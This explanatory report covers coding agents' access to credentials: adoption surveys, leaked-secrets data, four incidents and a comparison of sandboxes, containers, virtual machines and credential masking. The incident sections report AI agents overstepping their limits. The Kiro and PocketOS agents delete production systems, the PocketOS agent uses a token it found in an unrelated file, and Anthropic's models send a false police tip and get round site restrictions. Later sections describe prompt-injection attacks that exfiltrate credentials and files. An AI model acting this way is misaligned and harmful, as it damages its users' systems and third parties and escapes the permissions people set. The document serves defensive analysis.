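Other surveys give lower figures: 65% in the one that TechIntelPro describes, and nearly half in a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Zenity commissioned. When Omdia asked what influences companies' plans for agent identity, 23% of respondents included an internal incident involving an agent. Some companies may have had an incident without changing their plans, so 23% should be read as a minimum for that sample. These results suggest that agent incidents are common among companies that answer such surveys, but they don't establish a rate or show how many incidents involved a coding agent or a borrowed credential.

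Gravitee also reports that 47% of agents are neither actively monitored nor secured. It multiplies this by an estimated 3 million agents at large American and British firms to reach 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue" (47% of 3 million is closer to 1.4 million). The percentage relies on executives to estimate how many agents are unmonitored, which is hard for them to do.

### Coding agents on company machines

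Software that records activity gives more reliable numbers on adoption. Cyberhaven's data-security software, which companies install on employees' machines, records which AI tools run there. The June 2026 update of Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) found that the share of developers using AI coding assistants rose from 49.5% in December 2025 to 60.5% in May, then fell to 55.5% in June. The category includes tools such as GitHub Copilot, which many developers use only for suggestions, so the share running a full agent is probably lower. Cyberhaven's customers also pay to monitor their data, and adoption at other companies may be higher or lower.

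How often the agents run matters as much as how many developers have one. At companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, each machine launched the agent about 6.45 times a day on average, while the figure for Codex was 2.15. If each launch counted as a separate agent, 100 such machines would produce about 645 new agents a day, while Microsoft's inventory would show about 100 in total. Two companies with the same number of developers could report very different numbers of agents. In its survey on how many agents companies run, the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges confusion over what counts as an agent.

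Semperis asked what percentage of the workforce has AI installed on local machines, where it can access SSH and encryption keys. The overall figure was 40%, and 92% of respondents said at least some of their workforce did. The question is worded as if installed AI can always reach the keys, which is true of an agent without a sandbox but not of every chat application. Security staff would also have to guess the percentage unless they keep an inventory.

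It is less clear how many employees use coding agents through personal accounts. Cyberhaven's original January report found that one third of employees use personal accounts to reach generative AI tools, but that figure covers all such tools, most of which never run a command on a laptop.

Amplifying (2026) found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub, in data as of 1 December 2026. The true share is probably higher, because agents often leave no signature. The figure doesn't measure agent use within companies, which do most of their work in private repositories.

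### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, measures something closer to actual practice by scanning public GitHub commits for passwords, keys and tokens written into the code. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The record total is therefore not evidence that coding in general became more careless as AI tools spread.

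GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of commits that name Claude Code as co-author, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone, but by December it had fallen to 13, the same as the rate for people. GitGuardian suggests that better models or better working habits explain the fall, and notes that it followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

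The annual and monthly figures can't describe the same measure. The annual rate of 3.2% means at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is higher than any monthly figure, and an average can't exceed every value in it. GitGuardian may have filtered the two sets differently. The monthly series is more useful for judging current tools, and in that series the gap had closed by the end of 2025.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the agent. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as people's, so each had more lines that could contain a secret, although the sizes evened out by the end of the year. Commits "by people alone" also include agents' commits that carry no signature. Claude Code's users may also differ from other developers, in a year when 54% of GitHub's active public developers made their first commit. GitGuardian adds that developers control what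 they commit, so a leak reflects a human decision. This argument is less convincing where agents commit and merge code by themselves.

Counts of exposed secrets relate more directly to what a local agent can reach. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked when it checked. Some official setup guides show users how to put a key straight into such a file.

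GitGuardian also analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious code packages searched the machines that installed them for secrets. Across 6,943 machines it found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid, and each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The share of machines with more than ten secrets is about 30% in the full report but 44% on GitGuardian's web page. The distribution on that page supports the higher figure, since 3,074 machines fall above ten. But 59% of the machines were automated build servers rather than developers' computers, and all had installed a malicious package, so Alice's laptop may hold fewer secrets. An agent running there without a sandbox can still read the same files that the malicious package could.

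### The missing counts

The design of local coding agents is better evidence of how companies manage them than the surveys are. A local agent runs under its user's account by default, and over half of the developers at Cyberhaven's customers use coding assistants. Most companies with a sizeable development team therefore probably have agents working under employees' identities, including companies that answered "yes" in Semperis's survey.

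These sources don't show how large that group is. None of the surveys reports how many coding agents have their own credentials, or what share of the commands reaching a company's servers and cloud accounts under an employee's name came from an agent. A company could estimate the number of agents from its endpoint inventory and check each for a separate credential. Counting the agents' commands is harder, because the cloud and server logs would first have to distinguish the agent from the employee.

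## What has gone wrong when agents used credentials they could reach?

Individual cases can show how an agent comes to do damage with a credential, which surveys can't. In two of the four cases below, a coding agent destroyed a working system, one at Amazon in December 2025 and one at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. The third is a group of incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which its models acted on other organisations' websites. In the fourth, from August 2025, malware started coding agents that developers had already installed.

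All four cases became public because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents cause harm. They are more useful for judging whether a particular control would have stopped the damage.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (Financial Times, 19 February 2026) reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. The system, which customers use to explore their AWS costs, was down for 13 hours.

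Employees also told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, as on Alice's laptop. They said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required. One senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

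The next day, according to TechTarget, Amazon published a post disputing the Financial Times report. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said it affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, with no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

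In both accounts, an engineer had excessive permissions and an AI tool was in use. Amazon acknowledged this second point when it told the Financial Times it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". The accounts differ on the cause of the interruption and on its length, which Amazon calls brief without giving a figure. It is unclear from either account whether Kiro asked the engineer before deleting the environment. Either the engineer approved the deletion, or someone had changed Kiro's default of asking first.

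Amazon's distinction between access and autonomy is only partly convincing. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whoever issued the command, but the role doesn't explain why anyone deleted a customer-facing environment to fix a fault in it. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, and told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't check this. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it saw the lack of a second person's review as part of the problem, as well as the overly broad role.

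Three employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, the company's older coding assistant, was involved in a second, earlier outage. Amazon first responded that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its post then called the claim that a second event impacted AWS "entirely false". The two statements are compatible only if "AWS" in the post means AWS's services to customers.

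A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting they were prepared for. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. The company again blamed a user error, and said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

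### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run their operations. It hosted its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Most of the public account of what happened comes from a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

Crane was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, the agent hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. According to a post on bubbles.town, it then looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The agent made a single request to Railway's API, which took nine seconds and deleted the volume that held the production database.

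Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that point to a customer's site. But the token had blanket authority over Railway's functions, including the deletion of production volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company hadn't realised this. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the token wasn't restricted to staging. Like Alice's deployment token, it was a bearer token.

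The backups disappeared in the same request because Railway kept them in the volume they were meant to protect. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, according to the Particle.news summary *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The missing data included reservations and customer signups that rental teams needed that weekend. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups and changed its system so that deletions no longer take effect immediately, according to a second Particle.news summary, *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

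Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April, while the post on bubbles.town dates Crane's report of it to 25 April. Both dates are probably right, since Crane could have written about the deletion the next day. The 24th was also a Friday, which fits the trouble with weekend rentals.

Railway's recovery of the data and its change to deletions support Crane's account of what the token could do. The account of why the agent did it is much weaker because it draws on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge advises treating such details with caution, since a chatbot's reports about itself can be tricky. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer from the conversation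 in its prompt. It may get the sequence of commands right, because those are in the prompt, and still be wrong about why it ran them.

If the rules were there, they failed as Li and colleagues would expect of any rule in a prompt. The PocketOS agent also got its access differently from Kiro. Kiro's operator, an engineer, had knowingly let it use their permissions. Nobody gave the PocketOS agent the Railway token, but it could use the token because the user's account could read the file that contained it.

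### Anthropic's models on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers models under test or in use by Anthropic's own staff. None of the cases involved coding agents on a customer's laptops or an employee's password. They are relevant because the models used access that happened to be available, and Anthropic took weeks to notice.

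Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, some of them US government agencies at federal, state and local level, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Press coverage and the agencies' own statements have since identified two. The affected systems included the following:

- **A police tip form.** Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia Police Department. The form was open to anyone and didn't require a name.
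- **A state election dashboard.** Claude Mythos 5 queried aggregate vote counts in Georgia, using a token that the site issues to any visitor.
- **A local government's property map.** Mythos 5 reached data that normally costs a fee, with tokens that the website itself exposed.
- **A university's analysis server.** Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on it by exploiting a software flaw, without any credential.
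- **A real government form.** An unreleased research model submitted it in place of a practice copy.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of these cases in more detail. Anthropic classified most of the behaviour as persistence, or working around an obstacle instead of stopping, and found that many cases began with an unclear or impossible task. The PocketOS agent also met an obstacle, the credential mismatch, before it looked for a token.

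The Philadelphia case has the clearest timeline. An Anthropic model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but left it free to send forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. On 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives the 7 October date. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. They found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, but called the delay "unacceptable".

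It is harder to establish how long the other cases went undetected. A White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* puts the discovery of the incidents in late September, but the dates of most of the actions aren't public.

The Georgia case shows how hard it can be to decide whether an agent had permission. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, quote an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the model requested the token without being asked, and that the dashboard held information "normally available for a fee". The next day, the Georgia Secretary of State's office said Anthropic had confirmed that the agent did not bypass a paywall and had used the state's free public Data Hub, according to Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data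 and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute* (2026). Both sides agree that the model didn't access the voter registration system. The setting is also unclear, because Curi and Isenstadt describe a training run while the spokesperson describes an internal statistics project.

The dispute arises because "authorised" has two meanings. The model was authorised in the technical sense, because the state's server granted the request. But the server had no way to check whether the researcher or the state would have agreed to it. The same problem arose with the Railway token. Railway authorised the deletion as it was built to, although PocketOS had intended the token for domains.

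Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, when its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The White House statement described it more strongly, as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The known effects are a false tip that went to spam, other forms that models submitted by mistake, commands run on a university's server and some copied public data. No published account reports lasting damage, which supports Anthropic's view, although running commands on someone else's server is serious in itself. Criticism of the delay is fairer, because nobody at Anthropic knew for weeks that there was anything to assess.

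Anthropic has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations and added measures to detect and block such behaviour. When the company tested these measures, they blocked every reported case, but this is a weak test because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

### Nx and the agents that malware started

Nx is a tool for building and testing large code projects that developers install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, using a publishing token they had stolen through a flaw in the project's automated build process. npm accepted the packages as the maintainers' own because the token was valid. The malicious versions stayed available for a few hours.

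A package can include a script that npm runs during installation, under the account of whoever is installing it. The malicious Nx script therefore had the same permissions on a developer's machine as a local agent without a sandbox. According to the Nx maintainers' security advisory, it scanned the file system, collected credentials and posted them to a GitHub repository under the user's account.

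The script also checked whether Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q command-line tool was installed. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and told it to list files likely to hold keys, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. The script ran under the developer's account and its instructions reached the agent as the user's own request, so this was not prompt injection. The agent couldn't tell that the instructions came from malware rather than the developer.

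The agents gave the attackers no access that the script lacked. They saved the attackers from writing search rules for every kind of secret, and they moved part of the search into a program that many companies had approved. Endpoint software that recognises the agent and records which process started it would have had one sign of the attack, because a package installation had started the agent instead of a person at a terminal. GitHub recorded the secrets as published by the developers themselves.

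### Whose credential, and who had to approve

The table compares the cases, including three of Anthropic's that represent the different kinds of access. "Logs" includes any record that later helped someone reconstruct the event.

| Case | Whose credential | Scope | Approval required | What the logs showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | The engineer's role | Broader than Amazon expected | Kiro's own prompt, by default. No second person | Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, which is not public |
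| PocketOS | A company token made for managing domains | Nearly everything on Railway, including production | None at Railway | No Railway log is public. The agent's own explanation fills the gap |
| Philadelphia tip form | None | Open to the public | None for submitting forms | A tip without a name, flagged as spam. Anthropic's transcript identified the sender 72 days later |
| Georgia dashboard | A token issued to any visitor | Aggregate vote counts | None | Georgia checked the activity the day Anthropic contacted it, 8 October |
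| University server | None. The model used a software flaw | Running commands on the server | None | Anthropic's transcript |
| Nx | The developer's own account and logins | Every file the developer could read | The malware switched the agents' prompts off | Repositories of stolen secrets under the victims' names |

The agent did not have its own credential in any of these cases. In the two destructive cases, the companies were also wrong about the scope of the access and learned its true extent from the damage. Amazon's engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and PocketOS thought its token was for domains.

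### Would a particular control have prevented the harm?

The judgments below are inferences from the facts above, since nobody can rerun the events. They assume each control works as intended. Here, a "sandbox" limits both network connections and file access, and a "narrower credential" carries only the permissions the job needed.

| Case | Separate identity | Narrower credential | Sandbox | Second approver |
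|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Only if it had fewer permissions than the engineer | Yes | Unlikely, since the job required access to the cloud | Probably |
| PocketOS | No, because the agent used a token it found | Yes | Yes, if it hid the file or blocked the connection to Railway | Yes, if Railway had asked someone other than the agent |
| Philadelphia tip form | No | No credential to narrow | Yes, if it blocked live websites | Yes, if someone read each form before it went out |
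| Georgia dashboard | No | Only the state could have narrowed it | Yes, but at the cost of blocking the research | Only if the approver knew the site's terms |
| University server | No | No credential to narrow | Yes, if it blocked live websites | Probably, if the approver understood the command |
| Nx | No | Would have reduced the loss | Only if it enclosed the installation as well as the agent | Not on the developer's machine |

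A narrower credential would have been the most reliable protection in the two destructive cases. If the PocketOS agent's token had been able to change only domains, its request would have failed whatever the model had concluded about the mismatch. It isn't clear that PocketOS could have made such a token, though, because the post on bubbles.town lists the lack of environment limits on tokens among Railway's own gaps. If it couldn't, the fix was up to Railway. Amazon could have narrowed its engineer's role, but someone first had to notice that the role was too broad. An access review is meant to catch this, but it would have had to do so before the agent acted.

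The case for a second approver is strongest at Amazon, which had such a rule that the engineers didn't apply. A colleague shown a plan to delete a customer-facing environment would probably have objected. Manji's experience at Bashi AI is a reason for caution, because the second account there sometimes belonged to an agent session. At PocketOS, the deletion finished in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in, and a small company may have nobody to ask on a Friday. Railway's delay on deletions provides some of the same benefit without a second person, because the owner has time to notice and cancel. A delay would not have helped in Philadelphia, where a tip has its effect as soon as someone reads it.

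Approval also fails if the agent wrongly expects it later. In another of Anthropic's cases, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. According to Search Engine Journal, it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, which never appeared. Railway's interface had no confirmation page either.

A sandbox would have helped most with PocketOS, but only some sandboxes would have worked. One that restricts only where an agent can write would have let it read the token and call Railway. Codex's default of no network access for commands would have stopped the call, unless the user had allowed access for the staging work. It is doubtful that a sandbox would have helped with Kiro, because the task was to change a cloud environment and any sandbox would have had to allow those requests. In the Nx attack, the malware ran outside the agent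 from the start, so a sandbox around the agent would have limited what the agent could find but would not have stopped the script from reading files under the developer's account.

A separate identity alone would not have prevented any of these incidents. If Kiro had worked under its own role, Amazon could have prevented the deletion by withholding that permission, but it could also have narrowed the engineer's role. With a second role, though, the engineer could keep powers that the agent shouldn't have. At PocketOS, an agent with its own Railway account could still have found and used the stray token, and Railway would have applied the token's permissions, not the agent's. To prevent that, the provider has to refuse a token when the wrong program presents it.

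A separate identity could have let people find out sooner. The false tip the Philadelphia police received didn't identify its sender, so they had nobody to contact, and Anthropic had to find the submission in its own transcripts. If the form had named Anthropic's agent as the sender, the department could have complained in July.

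## How can an agent's reach be limited?

A company can put a boundary around an agent so that its commands cannot reach most of the developer's machine. The operating system or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) enforces the boundary, so it holds even when the model has followed an injected instruction. The company can also restrict or remove the credentials inside the boundary.

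The table lists five kinds of boundary, roughly from weakest to strongest. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) compares separate accounts, containers and virtual machines, and treats the boundary and the agent's authority inside it as separate matters. For example, a virtual machine that contains Alice's SSH key protects the staging servers less well than a simple sandbox that hides the key.

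| Boundary | What enforces it | What the agent can still reach | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on the same machine | The kernel, which confines each command to listed files and connections | The project, and often every file the developer can read | Some tools fail or need exceptions |
| Separate operating-system user | The kernel's ordinary permission checks | Files open to all accounts, and the network | Shared folders need extra permissions, and an administrator has to install system software |
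| Container | The kernel, which gives the container its own view of files, processes and network | Folders and secrets that someone puts inside, and the shared kernel | Someone has to build and update the container |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, which provides a separate kernel and virtual hardware | Everything inside the machine, and usually the internet | Memory, start-up time and a second system to maintain |
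| Remote environment | A container or virtual machine on other hardware | The code, credentials and network access that the session receives | Local files and internal servers are missing |

### Sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

Codex and Claude Code both build their sandboxes with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent program attaches a policy to each command it starts, and the kernel confines the command and every process it starts to that policy. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a check inside the agent program cannot control other programs that a command starts, and attackers often exploit this by calling a restricted tool through an approved one.

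The two products differ in their defaults, which OpenAI and Anthropic set out in their documentation:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On | Off until a user or administrator turns it on |
| Writable folders | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| Read-only files inside them | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Claude Code's own settings, MCP configuration, shell start-up files, editor settings, and the hooks and configuration in `.git` |
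| Network | Off | Through a proxy only, with an empty list of allowed domains |

The read-only files are meant to stop an agent from escaping the sandbox later. If a command could edit the agent's settings, it could grant itself permissions or add a hook, a script that the agent program runs automatically outside the sandbox. Making a Git commit writes to the `.git` folder, which Codex's sandbox doesn't allow, so Codex has to leave the sandbox to commit, while Claude Code can commit from inside.

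If someone turns on network access in Codex but not its network proxy, commands can connect anywhere. With the proxy on, they can reach only listed domains, and a blocked domain stays blocked even if a broader rule allows it. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can connect only to a proxy on the laptop, which checks the requested domain against a list of allowed domains. By default, a new domain triggers an approval prompt, but administrators can have the proxy refuse it instead.

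Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it, so a sandbox rule that hides the deployment token from shell commands does not stop the built-in file-reading tool from reading it. That tool needs its own permission rule. Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after asking, and it runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. Administrators can switch off both behaviours, but they cannot lock the list of commands that each developer exempts from the sandbox. The sandbox also does not run on native Windows.

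### OpenAI's settings on Alice's laptop

OpenAI (2026) published the settings under which its own staff use Codex. Suppose that Alice's company copies them:

- Codex may run only in its read-only mode or its workspace-write mode, so Alice cannot switch the sandbox off.
- Commands can write anywhere in `~/development`.
- The proxy allows `login.microsoftonline.com` and OpenAI's own subdomains, blocks `pastebin.com`, and holds requests to unfamiliar domains for approval.
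- The web search tool uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones.
- Codex keeps its own login and its MCP logins in the operating system's keyring instead of a plain file.
- Certain commands that only read information from GitHub or Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, run outside the sandbox without approval.

Under these settings, Alice's agent would need approval, from her or from an automatic reviewer, to list the databases, open the SSH session and push the commit, because the cloud provider, the staging server and the code repository are all missing from the list. If staging runs on Kubernetes, the agent could still read the staging logs without asking, and those logs are where the outsider planted an instruction in the earlier example.

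The agent could still read the deployment token, because none of the published settings restricts reading. It would have trouble sending the token to an attacker, whose domain would need approval. A company can block reading too by writing a stricter profile, such as the example in OpenAI's *Permissions* that denies access to every `.env` file in the workspace.

Three of the entries need adapting. The writable folder probably contains all of Alice's projects, so a mistake could damage more than the one with the failing test. OpenAI turns on a setting that lets Codex connect to programs on the same machine. According to Codex's documentation, this setting also opens private network addresses, where many companies keep their staging servers. If the administrator adds the cloud provider's domain to spare Alice the prompts, the sandbox won't stop the agent from using all of her role's permissions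 there, including any right to delete databases.

### What a sandbox costs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer need individual approval. However, some tools stop working. Docker, a common tool for running containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Plain SSH and most database drivers ignore the sandbox's proxy, so they cannot connect even to an allowed server. On macOS, Git over SSH also fails.

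Alice's task needs SSH, so she would have to add it to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Exempted commands run with her full access. If she exempts every SSH command, the agent can again reach every server that accepts her key. A narrower exemption for one server would help, but only if she makes the effort to write it.

Public complaints suggest that some users turn off an agent's sandbox when it gets in the way of their work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 41 of them, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off altogether. These reports are complaints, not a sample of all users,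 so they show how sandboxes fail but not how often.

### Separate accounts and containers

Alice's company could instead create a second account on her laptop, with its own user ID, and run the agent there. The kernel makes the same permission check as before, but now the IDs differ, so the agent cannot open her private SSH key or read the environment of her other programs. It can still read any file that is open to all accounts, and the separate account does not limit its network connections.

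This arrangement needs no new software, but someone has to give both Alice's account and the agent's account the right to edit the shared project folder. Nagashima adds that the agent needs administrator rights to install or repair system software, but that unrestricted administrator rights would remove any useful separation between the agent and Alice.

In a container, the kernel limits the agent to the folders that Alice has mounted and gives it a separate process list and network. The whole agent program can run inside, so its file tools, MCP servers and hooks fall within the same boundary. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* notes that this makes a container more complete than Claude Code's built-in sandbox. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish example containers with a firewall that blocks unlisted destinations.

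The container still shares the laptop's kernel, so malicious code can exploit a kernel flaw to take over the whole machine, which is why NVIDIA recommends virtual machines. A more ordinary weakness is what people put inside the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own protections turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in there, including Codex's login. Mounting Alice's home folder for convenience would undo most of the separation.

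Companies can't make Claude Code refuse to run outside a container. Anthropic calls a shared container configuration a convention rather than an enforcement boundary, and advises companies that want to require containers to use their device-management tools. The built-in sandbox is weaker than a container, but it is the only option that Claude Code enforces itself.

### Virtual machines and KVM-Agent

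A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must still break through the hypervisor to reach the laptop. Nagashima's open-source tool KVM-Agent relies on this isolation to give the agent full administrator rights inside an Ubuntu virtual machine, where it can install compilers or repair packages without asking. If something goes wrong, the user can delete the virtual machine and create another.

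KVM-Agent limits an agent's reach mainly by keeping things out of its virtual machine. It mounts no folders from the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine, and the user's passwords, recovery keys and administrative browser sessions stay on the host. To log the agent in to GitHub or a model provider, the user approves the login in the host's browser, and the virtual machine receives only a token. Nagashima intends each virtual machine to serve one project, but the software does not enforce this.

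Nagashima accepts several risks in exchange:

- If an attacker takes over the virtual machine, the project's code, data and tokens are exposed. Nagashima says the design suits research projects where keeping the source code secret is not a primary requirement.
- The internet is open by default, because agents need to download software. A firewall blocks private addresses, but it runs inside the virtual machine, and an agent with administrator rights can switch it off.
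- The clipboard works across the boundary, so that users can copy login links. Anything that Alice copies on the host may therefore reach the agent.
- Deleting the virtual machine does not cancel a token that someone has already stolen from it.

The evidence for KVM-Agent is still limited. Nagashima's small team has used it in four projects and found the upkeep manageable, but has not yet measured its speed or tested its controls against a fully compromised virtual machine. Nagashima cites other studies in which a KVM machine reached 95.9% of normal performance when compiling the Linux kernel and lost 6% on a set of scientific computing tasks. NVIDIA also considers the overhead often small compared with the time spent on model calls.

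Endpoint software on the laptop cannot monitor activity inside a virtual machine, just as it cannot inside a container. After business customers asked about this in Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. It concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

KVM-Agent would protect Alice's other projects and her personal files, but it would help less with staging. If the staging servers have private addresses, the firewall blocks them. To let the agent reach them, the company would have to open a path through the firewall and put a staging credential in the virtual machine. The credential's permissions would then determine what the agent could do to staging.

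### Remote environments

A remote session begins without any of the files or logins on Alice's laptop. Codex's cloud service runs each task in a container that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the company configured, for example to download private packages. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the company has enabled internet access.

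Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, with network access limited by default to a list of allowed domains. All Git traffic goes through the proxy that holds Alice's GitHub token. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before it attaches the token.

Of the five, this separation protects the laptop best, and it suits work that needs only the repository. It suits Alice's task less well, because the test passes on her laptop and fails in staging, and the remote session has neither environment. Connecting the session to staging means giving it a credential again. The code also leaves the company's hardware. A company can avoid this by hosting Claude Code's remote sessions on its own servers, but then it has to provide the isolation and network controls itself.

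### Keeping credentials out of reach

In a February 2026 exercise, Anthropic tested how well Claude's own judgment protects credentials. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limiting network access and hiding the credential files from Claude would have prevented this.

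A less drastic measure than hiding a credential is to limit what it can do and for how long, so that a thief can do less with it. Nagashima recommends GitHub tokens that cover only one project's repositories, carry only the permissions needed and expire. NVIDIA advises starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding those the task needs, ideally from a broker, a service that issues short-lived tokens on demand. The service that accepts the token has to support these limits, and Railway apparently gave PocketOS no way to restrict a token to a single environment.

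The agent can also work with a credential that it never holds. Claude Code's version, which Anthropic calls masking, works as follows:

1. Claude Code replaces the real token with a placeholder in the environment of sandboxed commands.
2. The agent runs a command, and the command sends a request that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the request and checks whether the destination may receive this token.
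4. If it may, the proxy swaps in the real token and forwards the request.

If an injected instruction makes the agent send its environment variables to an attacker, the attacker gets a placeholder instead of the real credential. The user or the company has to name each credential to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list, and the proxy can decrypt traffic only with an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not credential files. It blocks those files instead, so any tool that logs in with one fails inside the sandbox.

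Masking a token prevents its theft but not its misuse. A proxy that attached the PocketOS token to every request for Railway would have attached it to the deletion too. Filtering by domain is also imprecise, because one domain can offer many functions. For example, a token for Alice's repository might let the agent publish her code on a public GitHub page.

An outsider reported a flaw in Cowork that let an attacker steal a user's files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork cannot work without Anthropic's domain. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It now treats each entry on an allowlist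 as a grant of every function available at that domain. This is a reason to keep OpenAI's wildcard for its own subdomains out of Alice's settings unless her work needs it.

### Aegis OS

Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, combines a sandbox, a masking proxy and a working copy of the project. The aim is to ask for approval when changes leave the sandbox, instead of before each command. A session has three stages:

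1. Aegis OS makes a copy of the project. The copy shares unchanged data with the original, so on a Mac it takes about 6 milliseconds for 1,000 files.
2. The agent edits, builds and tests inside the copy without any prompts. It receives placeholders instead of credentials, and the proxy checks the type of request and the path as well as the domain.
3. When the agent has finished, Aegis OS merges the changes into the real project once a person approves. The person can also grant a lease, which approves further merges for a limited time, such as an hour.

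Some files always need a fresh approval, even during a lease. They include Git hooks, build scripts and the files that control automated tests, because other programs may run them automatically after the merge.

To estimate how many prompts this saves, Zhao took the logs of 52 real coding-agent sessions, with 28,087 tool calls, and counted how often each approach would have interrupted the user:

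| Approach | Prompts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 14,974 | – |
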